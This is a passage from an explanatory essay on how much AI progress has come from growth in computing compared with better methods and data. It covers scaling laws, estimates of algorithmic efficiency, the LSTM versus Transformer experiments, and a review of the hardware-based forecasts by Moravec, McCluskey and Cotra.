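Errors in the compute estimates matter less. If the estimate for Grok 4 were wrong by a factor of three, the number of doublings would change by less than two, and the average doubling time would still be about eight months.

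A bigger problem is that the two systems are different kinds of project. A small research group trained the zip-code reader on one workstation, using an amount of compute close to the trend for its time. Grok 4 is the largest known training run of a company that owns one of the world's biggest supercomputers. Replacing Grok 4 with gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model from August 2025 that used about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, removes almost seven of the 53 doublings and lengthens the average doubling time to more than nine months. A line fitted to many systems, like the one Sevilla and colleagues drew, depends much less on which systems are chosen.

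## How much capability comes from more computing, and how much from better methods?

By most estimates, better methods and data cut the computing a language network needs for a given result several-fold every year. The computing used for training has recently grown about fivefold a year, so the two causes look similar in size. But experiments since late 2025 suggest that much of the gain credited to methods appears only in large training runs and would have been small on the computers of the 1990s.

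### Scaling laws

In 1993, training on a large dataset was so slow that Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Labs looked for a way to drop weak classifiers early. In *Learning Curves* (1993), they proposed a way to predict how good a classifier would become before training it on all the data. A learning curve shows how error falls as the number of training examples grows. Its two important features are the level at which the error settles and how fast it gets there. They demonstrated the procedure on single-layer and multilayer networks.

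Later researchers fitted similar curves to much larger networks. Hestness and colleagues called their 2017 paper *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI followed in 2020 with formulas for language networks, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised them in 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give Hoffmann's formula with its constants:

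loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

- The loss is the network's average error in predicting the next token of a text, measured by the negative logarithm of the right token's probability.
- N is the number of weights, and the term with N is the error that comes from having too small a network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data, and the term with D is the error that comes from having too little text.
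- 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited weights and text, because no reader can predict every word.

A network with a billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens of text, has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 7.6% for the right token. Training it takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token.

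Suppose the developer has a hundred times as much compute. Spending it all on a larger network lowers the loss to 2.30, and spending it all on more text lowers it to 2.19. Using it for both, with ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, lowers the loss to 2.13. If only one of the two grows, the shortage of the other soon accounts for most of the remaining error.

Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about how to split additional compute between weights and text. Under Kaplan's rule, a network given a hundred times as much compute should have about 29 times as many weights but train on only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that weights and text should grow in equal proportion. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later studies traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the test networks and partly to leaving out the weights in word tables.

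If a developer always chooses the best split, the loss above the irreducible part falls as a power of training compute. The power is small, so progress is expensive. With a power of 0.05, halving this part of the loss takes

2^(1 ÷ 0.05) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000 times as much compute.

At fivefold growth a year, that takes between eight and nine years. At the rate before 2010, with a doubling every 20 months, it would have taken 33 years. Measured powers are somewhat higher:

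| Network | Power | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.05 | 1,050,000 times |
| LSTM, Gundlach and colleagues | 0.067 | 31,000 times |
| Transformer, Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 1,700 times |
| Transformer, Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 90 times |

The last two rows describe the same kind of network, but the amounts of compute they imply differ about twentyfold. Hoffmann's team used different text and split it into tokens differently, so a measured power depends on the experiment.

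### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

A lower loss is useful only if it makes a network better at some task. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured performance on real tasks in five fields, mostly with programs that are not neural networks. They then fitted a straight line between performance and the logarithm of computing power:

| Field | Measure of performance | Effect of ten times the computing | Variation explained |
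|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating, from games against people and, after 2006, against other programs | +242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating, worked out from the opponent's rank and handicap | +246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Average error in US temperature forecasts three days ahead | −0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match between the predicted and the real shape, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 87% |
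| Oil exploration | Share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that succeeded | +43 percentage points | 85% |

Steady gains needed exponentially more computing in all five fields. The error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. If the fitted trend continues, reducing the error by one more degree would require about a thousand times as much computing.

The structure of the problems explains some of this, because each small improvement multiplies the computing needed. A weather model divides the air into boxes, and halving the length, width and height of each box gives eight times as many boxes. If each chess player has ten possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 sequences, and looking six ahead means checking a million.

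The percentages in the last column do not separate the effect of computing from that of methods. Computers and programs improved over the same years, so a trend line for one also reflects the other. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this by crediting computing "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They argue that computing caused the gains, because engineers test this directly. A weather service can let a one-hour forecast run for two hours and see whether it gets better. A second argument is that owners paid hundreds of millions of dollars for such computers. Both arguments show that computing helps, but they don't establish its share of the gains.

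In chess, a gain of 242 points for ten times the computing is about 73 points per doubling, and the straight line implies the same gain at every level. But when Hippke slowed down a single program, Stockfish, doubling the computing added far more points at the slowest settings than at the fastest. If returns shrink like this within one program but stayed steady over sixty years of chess programs, new methods probably contributed to the gains. In Go, where computing explains only 49% of the variation, a new search method in 2006 brought a large jump.

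Some of the data are also thin. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable computing figures for only five systems. For oil, they planned to study four companies but kept only BP. They calculated the 43 points after removing a steady decline as the easier wells ran out.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method needs 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a certain score and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, efficiency has tripled. Researchers often multiply this gain by the actual training compute to get the "effective compute", the amount the old method would have needed for the same result.

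Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI compared the training compute needed in different years to match AlexNet at image recognition. According to Gundlach and colleagues, they found that it fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives a higher estimate for image networks, from Erdil and Besiroglu in 2022, of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold.

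Language networks have no such lasting test, so researchers estimate progress from whatever networks exist. Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model that related the error of hundreds of networks to their size, training data and date. They attributed the improvement that size and data could not explain to better methods. By this estimate, better methods improved pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

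Two much higher estimates came out in December 2025. Ho and colleagues, this time using measures of general capability, got about sixfold a year with their main method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, put the figure at 16- to 60-fold a year. That estimate came from drawing a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used the least training compute for their level of capability.

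| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.8 to 6 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language, pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Language, mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
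| Ho and colleagues (2025), simple regression | The same | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct observation | The same | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI (2025) | Language, all training, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

Some of the ranges are 95% intervals, Erdil and Besiroglu's is an 80% interval, and MIRI's is an 80% range around an overall guess of 20-fold. Anson Ho, who led both language studies, reviews the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold, and he adds that this guess might change from one day to the next.

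### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the gap comes from measuring different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, while MIRI's figure includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Ho and a colleague estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests, which a study ending in 2023 does not include.

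MIRI also measures catching up, which means reaching a level someone else has already reached. A developer who is catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the language network BERT with 3% of its training compute. The usual count leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so DistilBERT looks more than thirty times as efficient. Distillation helps far less in reaching a level that no model has reached before.

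Small samples are another problem. Fitting a trend line to the most efficient models requires several models of similar ability with known training compute, and there are few. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for twelve months, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. Epoch AI treats such results as outliers, but less extreme ones can still distort an average.

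Statistical models don't depend on single pairs, but they need assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. But the developers with the most computing may also have had the best methods, which would make it impossible to separate the two effects on error with such a model. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

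The share of growth credited to better methods depends on the estimate of how quickly they improve efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold, and methods supply about 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If methods become ten times as efficient each year, they supply about 60%. Neither share can be right for the whole period since the 1950s, because training compute grew much more slowly before 2010 and nobody has a comparable efficiency estimate for those decades.

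### Removing one improvement at a time

All the language estimates above measure the contribution of better methods as the improvement that more computing doesn't explain, without identifying the methods. This is a weakness because the highest rates are hard to reconcile with what developers changed. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet both are Transformers with broadly similar designs.

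Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the missing improvements by experiment. They started from a small Transformer with 3.6 million weights, changed one component at a time to an older version, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss:

| Modern component | Older version | Gain from the modern one |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each block | Rescaling them after it | 1.87-fold |
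| AdamW | Plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Encoding with fixed sine waves | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside the units | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Modern learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | less than 1.05-fold |

None of these reached a factor of two. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four modern components together to imitate a 2017 Transformer, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, much less than the 3.55-fold loss predicted from testing each component separately. Developers chose these components to work together, so replacing only one with an older version makes the others work less well, and the separate tests exaggerate each one's value.

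The full change from an older type of network to the modern Transformer brought a 7.9-fold gain at this scale. Other studies give rough estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Including these raises the total to about 76-fold. The 2024 estimate of 22,000-fold is nearly 300 times as large.

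### Gains that grow with scale

The older network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. It was the standard choice for language before the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 to 29 million weights, and LSTMs from 1.6 to 20.5 million. They fitted a line to the best results for each amount of compute, leaving out runs below 10¹⁶ FLOP.

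The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, with a power of 0.093 against 0.067 for the LSTM, so the size of its advantage depends on the target loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The imitation of a 2017 Transformer had a power of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the many small changes since 2017 shifted the loss curve a little without making it much steeper.

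Extending these lines to a typical large run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives the following gains over an LSTM:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule
- 3.7-fold from switching to Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute between weights and text
- 2.6-fold from everything else

Multiplied together, the gains from better methods come to about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. Two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Both help more in larger training runs, so a developer who kept using those two methods and only bought more chips would have appeared to make algorithmic progress every year.

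The rate of improvement therefore depends on the baseline model. If a developer trains ever larger Transformers with mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues assume doubles efficiency at any size, the efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, it stays at a factor of two, so the growth rate is zero.

### How solid is the extrapolation?

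The 352-fold figure comes from experiments far smaller than the runs it describes. If the difference between the two powers were 25% larger or smaller, with the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Gundlach and colleagues add that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, plain gradient descent looked hopeless for Transformers until researchers found settings that nearly closed the performance gap.

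Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic because it extends the lines across about five powers of ten. Ho also points to an improvement that steeper lines cannot explain. He thinks models got better over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests better data.

Gundlach and colleagues trained every network on the same text, so their results don't measure the effect of data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that more computing doesn't explain. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining each year's public network designs from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections. They compared the results on ten fairly easy tests, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run.

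Newer training text raised efficiency 12-fold, and newer model designs raised it 3.7-fold. The oldest text collection held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, while the newest drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to choose useful pages. Measured together, the two improvements raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, again more than the combined measurement.

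These results are compatible with the LSTM experiments, because Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also found only small gains over the period their designs span. If compute grows fivefold a year, and methods and data together contribute 1.57-fold a year, methods and data would account for just over a fifth of the growth in effective compute. Patel and Han warn that their runs are too small to show some of the gains, and they did not test post-training.

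### A modern method on a 1990s machine

LeNet-5 took about 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP to train in 1998. If the 22,000-fold gain applied at every scale, 2023 methods using that much compute would have matched older methods using 5.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, more than a tenth of AlexNet's training compute. If the gain were eightfold, as in the small experiments, they would have matched older methods using 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, about what TD-Gammon had used several years earlier.

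Even eightfold may be too high. The fitted lines for the Transformer and the LSTM, extended to smaller computing budgets, meet at roughly 10¹³ FLOP, so on LeNet-5's budget a Transformer would have predicted text no better than an LSTM, a design from 1997. This calculation is weak evidence on its own, because it extrapolates three orders of magnitude below the tested range and concerns text rather than images of digits.

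Gundlach and colleagues compare gains from methods with gains from hardware. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from methods might be only 20-fold, while Moore's law alone makes computing about 32 times cheaper in ten years. For someone with a small computer, waiting for a better one could have helped more than a decade of research on methods. The small gain from methods at this scale agrees with the failure of the miniature Transformer that Karpathy tried on the 1989 zip-code task.

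Better data may lose less of its value on an old machine. Patel and Han suggest that careful data selection helps small networks most, because they have little room for useless text, whereas a large network can absorb nearly everything. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering data helped when compute was low and hurt when it was high. Someone travelling back to 1998 might therefore achieve more with a well-chosen dataset than with a new network design. But if a modern network had labelled the data, the dataset would itself be partly a product of modern computing.

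### Why the two cannot be cleanly separated

Credit is hard to divide between computing and methods even when the method stays the same. On the fitted lines, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute to the power of about 0.28, so multiplying training compute by 1,000 makes the advantage about seven times as large. This sevenfold gain requires both the extra compute and the Transformer, so crediting it to only one of them is an arbitrary choice.

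Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, quantified this using an earlier version of the LSTM study, whose estimates were higher. In that version, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 when compute followed its actual growth, but 155-fold when compute was fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Fixing compute lengthened the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to 13, and most of the remaining gain came from the Transformer. Forethought also notes that mixture of experts was counted as a constant twofold gain, while two later studies found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that kept growing with compute.

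Better methods also allow researchers to use more computing. Patel and Han argue that new designs were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible, rather than because they saved operations. In a big network, corrections can grow out of control, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. A method that prevents a crash may barely improve efficiency in a small test, even though large runs would fail without it.

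Finding better methods takes computing too, as Gwern argued. Methods whose advantage grows with scale strengthen his case, because a well-tuned older method can easily hide that advantage on a small computer. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version would beat an LSTM so clearly on current machines that someone would soon notice.

Some direct evidence supports this. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so a developer has to pay for large tests to weed them out. Kaplan's rule, a documented case, came from networks that were too small, and developers who followed it would have wasted compute until larger experiments corrected it. Ho adds that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, even if someone had thought of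 it.

The experiments with LSTMs suggest that the necessary scale can be modest, at least for researchers who already know what to look for. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final tests on eight data-centre chips in three days, and the Transformer's steeper line was visible in runs of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. In 2012, AlexNet's two gaming cards could have finished a 10¹⁷ FLOP run in just over a day, while the processor that trained LeNet-5 would have taken more than 200 years.

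## How well did forecasts based on hardware trends turn out?

Since the late 1980s, forecasts of how fast and cheap computers would become have mostly come true. Forecasts of what those computers would be able to do have a worse record, though it is too early to judge many of them. Hans Moravec, Peter McCluskey and Ajeya Cotra all published enough of their reasoning for others to check it. Each estimated how much computing a human brain does and how fast computing was growing or getting cheaper, then worked out when computers would match the brain.

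### Moravec's first forecast

In the 1970s, Moravec was a student at Stanford trying to make a vehicle steer by television camera, and his program needed several minutes to process each image. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), his adviser John McCarthy believed existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) that the PDP-10, the standard research computer, was about a million times too slow.

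He reached that figure in two ways. By his estimate, the human visual system performs a simple operation, such as detecting edges, on a million-point picture 10,000 times a second. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do it once, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He also compared switching rates. If 40 billion neurons can each turn on or off a thousand times a second, they make 4 × 10¹³ changes a second, compared with about 8.5 × 10⁶ for the PDP-10. That ratio is nearly 5 million, which he rounded to a million.

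Moravec thought $1,000 would buy a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. He expected prices to fall 100-fold in the next five years, as manufacturers put microprocessors into stoves and cars, and another tenfold in the five years after that. In about ten years, a million dollars would buy the power of a million PDP-10s and put "human equivalence within reach".

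This forecast failed. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) puts the price of a 1-MIPS personal computer in 1990 at $1,000. A PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS, so computing had only just reached the price he had assumed for the 1970s. A million dollars then bought about a thousandth of the computing power he had forecast. It bought the forecast amount by 2004 at the latest. That year, by Moravec's account, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations per second.

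### From the retina to the brain

For his later forecasts, Moravec compared the eye with a computer program. The retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement, and robot vision programs do much the same. This is the 1998 version of the calculation:

- detections in one image: 1 million
- instructions per detection in an efficient program: 100
- images per second: 10
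- computing power of the retina: 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS
- volume of the brain divided by volume of the retina: 100,000
- computing power of the brain: 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

In 1988 he had scaled up by number of neurons instead of volume and arrived at 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

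Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the brain emulation study, questioned Moravec's extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that the retina is unusually regular and highly optimized. He preferred to count neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too small, but his own numbers imply that it was too large, since a smaller multiplier lowers the estimate of the brain's computing power. His second estimate, based on the number of signals passing between groups of neurons, was 100 times higher than Moravec's, at 10¹⁰ MIPS.

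Moravec replied that the evolutionary burden of tissue depends on its volume, so computing per unit of volume should be similar throughout the brain. He accepted that his figure could be too high or too low.

Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Since Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, Moravec suggested that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that efficiency. If the estimate had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have seemed just as plausible.

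### Did Moravec predict 2010 or 2028?

Later writers disagree about what Moravec forecast in 1988. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opens *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) with an imaginary conversation in which Moravec says he expects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". Yudkowsky uses this as his first example of a failed forecast based on biology.

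In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, or by about 2028. In a separate hardware forecast, he wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would match it by 2030.

Moravec's other writings mostly give similar forecasts. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he predicted robots with most human abilities in the 2030s. He once suggested, by analogy with the pace of evolution, that truly smart machines ought to exist by 2010, but that argument did not depend on the price of computing.

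Yudkowsky's reading raises a fair question. If computing power is the main obstacle, shouldn't human-level AI first appear on the most expensive machine available, years before it runs on a personal computer? Moravec answered that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to create one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", so AI would have to wait until its hardware cost about $1,000. That assumption now looks wrong, since companies spend far more than $20 million on a single training run.

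### The hardware arrived, except for the memory

Moravec's 1988 hardware forecast was too cautious. The Virginia Tech machine reached 10 trillion operations per second in 2004 for less than the $10 million he had allowed. In 2017 Nvidia began selling the GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 gaming card with a peak speed of about 11 trillion FLOP/s. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the forecast "remarkably accurate", though one of his questions is which part was only accidentally right.

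In 1998 Moravec raised the target to 100 million MIPS and expected home computers to reach it before 2030. A personal computer of 1997 offered just over 100 MIPS, so the forecast required about 20 doublings. At one doubling a year, the rate he saw in the late 1990s, computers would have reached the target in about 2017. If power doubled every 18 months, they would have reached it in 2027, and if it doubled every two years, in 2037.

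Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in January 2025, has a peak speed of about 105 trillion FLOP/s. Its list price of $1,999 is close to $1,000 in 1998 money. By this measure the forecast came true five years early, although MIPS and FLOP/s have no fixed conversion rate, few programs reach a chip's peak speed, and the price excludes the rest of the computer.

The speed came from a graphics card, not the main processor. Moravec had expected general-purpose computers to overtake specialized hardware, as they had overtaken the neural network chips of the early 1990s. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, objected in the commentary that a cheap machine could get much of its power from added chips. He was right in general, though he was thinking of chips with reprogrammable wiring.

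Memory has not kept up with processing speed. Moravec estimated that the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, hold about one byte each, or 100 million megabytes. This fit his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain's processing speed, because computers had usually had about one megabyte per MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about a three-thousandth of his figure, so a home computer that meets his full specification is still a long way off.

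### Robots that never came

In his 1991 essay, Moravec separately predicted when robots would gain particular abilities. He expected general-purpose robots with about the brainpower of a reptile to clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals and tune up cars between 2000 and 2010. Robots would learn from experience in the 2010s, rehearse tasks in a simulated world in the 2020s, and reason in the 2030s.

The first stage of Moravec's forecast did not arrive on time, and he got the order of the stages wrong. As Gwern notes, language models write, program and reason well, while robots remain largely confined to factories. Moravec had said, with good reason, that reasoning would be the easier part, but he thought a useful machine would need to master seeing and moving first. Although he forecast computing power correctly, he listed neural networks, the method that would make the most of it, among the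 1980s fads that worked in simple demonstrations and then failed on real problems.

Moravec's dates for human-level ability also moved later. His 1988 book implied about 2028, and his 1991 essay implied the 2030s. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he expected machines running 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after they reached homes.

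Moravec based his case that ability follows hardware mainly on robots. According to him, a computer of 1 MIPS could follow a white line, one of 10 MIPS could track a patch of grey, and one of 100 MIPS could follow a road. The economist Robin Hanson objected that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because these fields needed so much computing. Those researchers worked on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which a faster computer would not supply. Moravec replied that human intuition "requires Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", which describes today's language models fairly well.

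Hanson also asked why, if computing power determines the pace of progress, funders did not dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS computers, and computing power per dollar doubles every year, so they reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. With the same budget, ten researchers with $10 million computers could reach that level in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time.

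Hanson pointed out that the model did not say how many trials the work would need or what each would cost. If extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of researchers that day. Predicting when a capability will arrive therefore requires estimating both when the hardware will be available and how much research must happen before and after that date.

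### McCluskey's forecast of 2017

McCluskey, who had trained networks on share prices in 1993, tried to include that research time in a forecast on Bayesian Investor in December 2017. He estimated when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most kinds of mental work. He gave only about a 60% chance that computing power would be the most important factor in how fast AI would take off.

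Apart from Hinton's remarks about slow computers, McCluskey's reasons came from software and biology. Researchers had found that in several fields, better algorithms improved performance about as fast as better hardware did. McCluskey thought this was partly because faster computers let people test more algorithms and partly because nobody studies fields where algorithms have stopped improving. He suspected that sorting, file compression and database searches were such fields.

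The biological argument was that evolution had already found good general learning methods, and that brains then improved mainly by getting bigger. Gorillas and orangutans spend eight or nine hours a day feeding, which seems to be about the most a primate can manage. Their brains are smaller than the pattern in other primates would predict, which suggests that food limited their brain size. McCluskey thinks humans do better mostly because they can build on each other's knowledge, and secondarily because they have larger brains.

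AI Impacts had collected estimates of the computing power of a human-level system, and he used the middle three, which ran from 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP/s. Even the lowest of these is a hundred times Moravec's figure for the brain. At 2015 prices, running such a system would have cost between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour. He expected AI computing to become about ten times cheaper per decade and thought organizations would pay between $100,000 and $1 million an hour.

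In the worst case, the price would have to fall tenfold four times, from $1 billion to $100,000. Each tenfold drop could take up to 12 years, for a total of 48 years, until 2063. With middle values of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and $500,000 an hour, the hardware was already affordable in 2017.

McCluskey then added 10 to 30 years for research. He guessed that developers would need one to three years of human-equivalent computing to train a system with most of the abilities of a five-year-old child, and that they would have to do this tens to thousands of times before one system developed the abilities of a capable adult. He expected the chance of AGI arriving in any given year to peak in the mid to late 2030s, and said he would consider his approach mistaken if AGI had not arrived by 2100. He warned that the post had "annoyingly uncertain conclusions".

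One year at each of his speeds can be compared with actual training runs:

| Assumed speed of the brain | Operations in one year | Comparable training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 3 × 10²³ | GPT-3 (2020) |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 3 × 10²⁶ | Slightly less than Grok 4 (2025) |
| 10²² FLOP/s | 3 × 10²⁹ | About 600 times Grok 4 |

Developers have done many training runs larger than GPT-3 without producing AGI, so the lowest estimate now looks doubtful, unless the right method was missing. The middle estimate is still open, because he expected tens to thousands of trials and a single run on that scale is only one of them.

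McCluskey's hardware forecast was too low. He expected the price of computing to fall tenfold per decade, which means a dollar would buy 26% more computing each year. Epoch AI finds that computing per dollar has grown 49% a year for AI chips since 2023, a rate that gives a tenfold increase in less than six years. McCluskey also expected shipments of AI chips to grow by only about 15% a year, and he attributed a fair amount of Nvidia's then-recent growth to fads. The cost of leading training runs has since grown several-fold a year.

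### Cotra's Biological Anchors

Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to train a network with comparable abilities. Her report was about "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) reports that she put the chance of such AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

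The "anchors" are guesses at the training compute that such a system would need. The most important ones start from the computing power of the human brain and add a time horizon, the length of the tasks the system must learn to plan. With the same amount of computing, a system that gets feedback after a few seconds can learn from many more attempts than one that must act for a year before getting any. Cotra calculated the compute required for horizons from seconds to years. Her highest anchor was the computing done by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them.

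She then estimated when developers could afford that much computing, using the growth in spending, the fall in the price of computing, and algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying their yearly growth rates gives the growth in effective compute.

### Which error moved the date most?

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, used a 2025 assessment by John Crox to compare Cotra's inputs with estimates by Epoch AI. Crox assessed Tom Davidson's later version of the model, but most of the assessment also applies to Cotra's. Cotra and Davidson had both expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

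The forecasts were close on spending and the price of computing. Training runs also grew longer, which the forecasts left out, so the computing used in training grew somewhat faster than predicted. The largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which was forecast to improve by 30% a year but, by Epoch AI's estimate, improved by 200% a year, or threefold.

A simplified version of the model shows how much each error mattered. Alexander describes the gap between the computing of 2020 and the requirement as about twelve powers of ten. At constant growth, the time needed to cross it is

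years = 12 ÷ logarithm of yearly growth

Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 shows that Cotra's inputs imply growth of about 2.8-fold a year in actual computing, against 3.6-fold in the review's figures. (The second 3.6 matches her forecast for effective compute only by coincidence.)

| Inputs | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Actual computing corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
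| Efficiency corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting efficiency alone moves the date forward by about nine years, and correcting computing alone moves it forward by about four. The dates are only illustrative, because Cotra's full model spread its probability over very different requirements and had a later median. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the result was 2030.

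Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's estimate for image recognition, an improvement of about 68% a year, which she lowered to 30%. She reasoned that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test with a clear score than on transformative AI, where nobody could yet measure progress directly. She also thought such a system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Keeping the 68% rate would have removed nearly a third of the error on a logarithmic scale.

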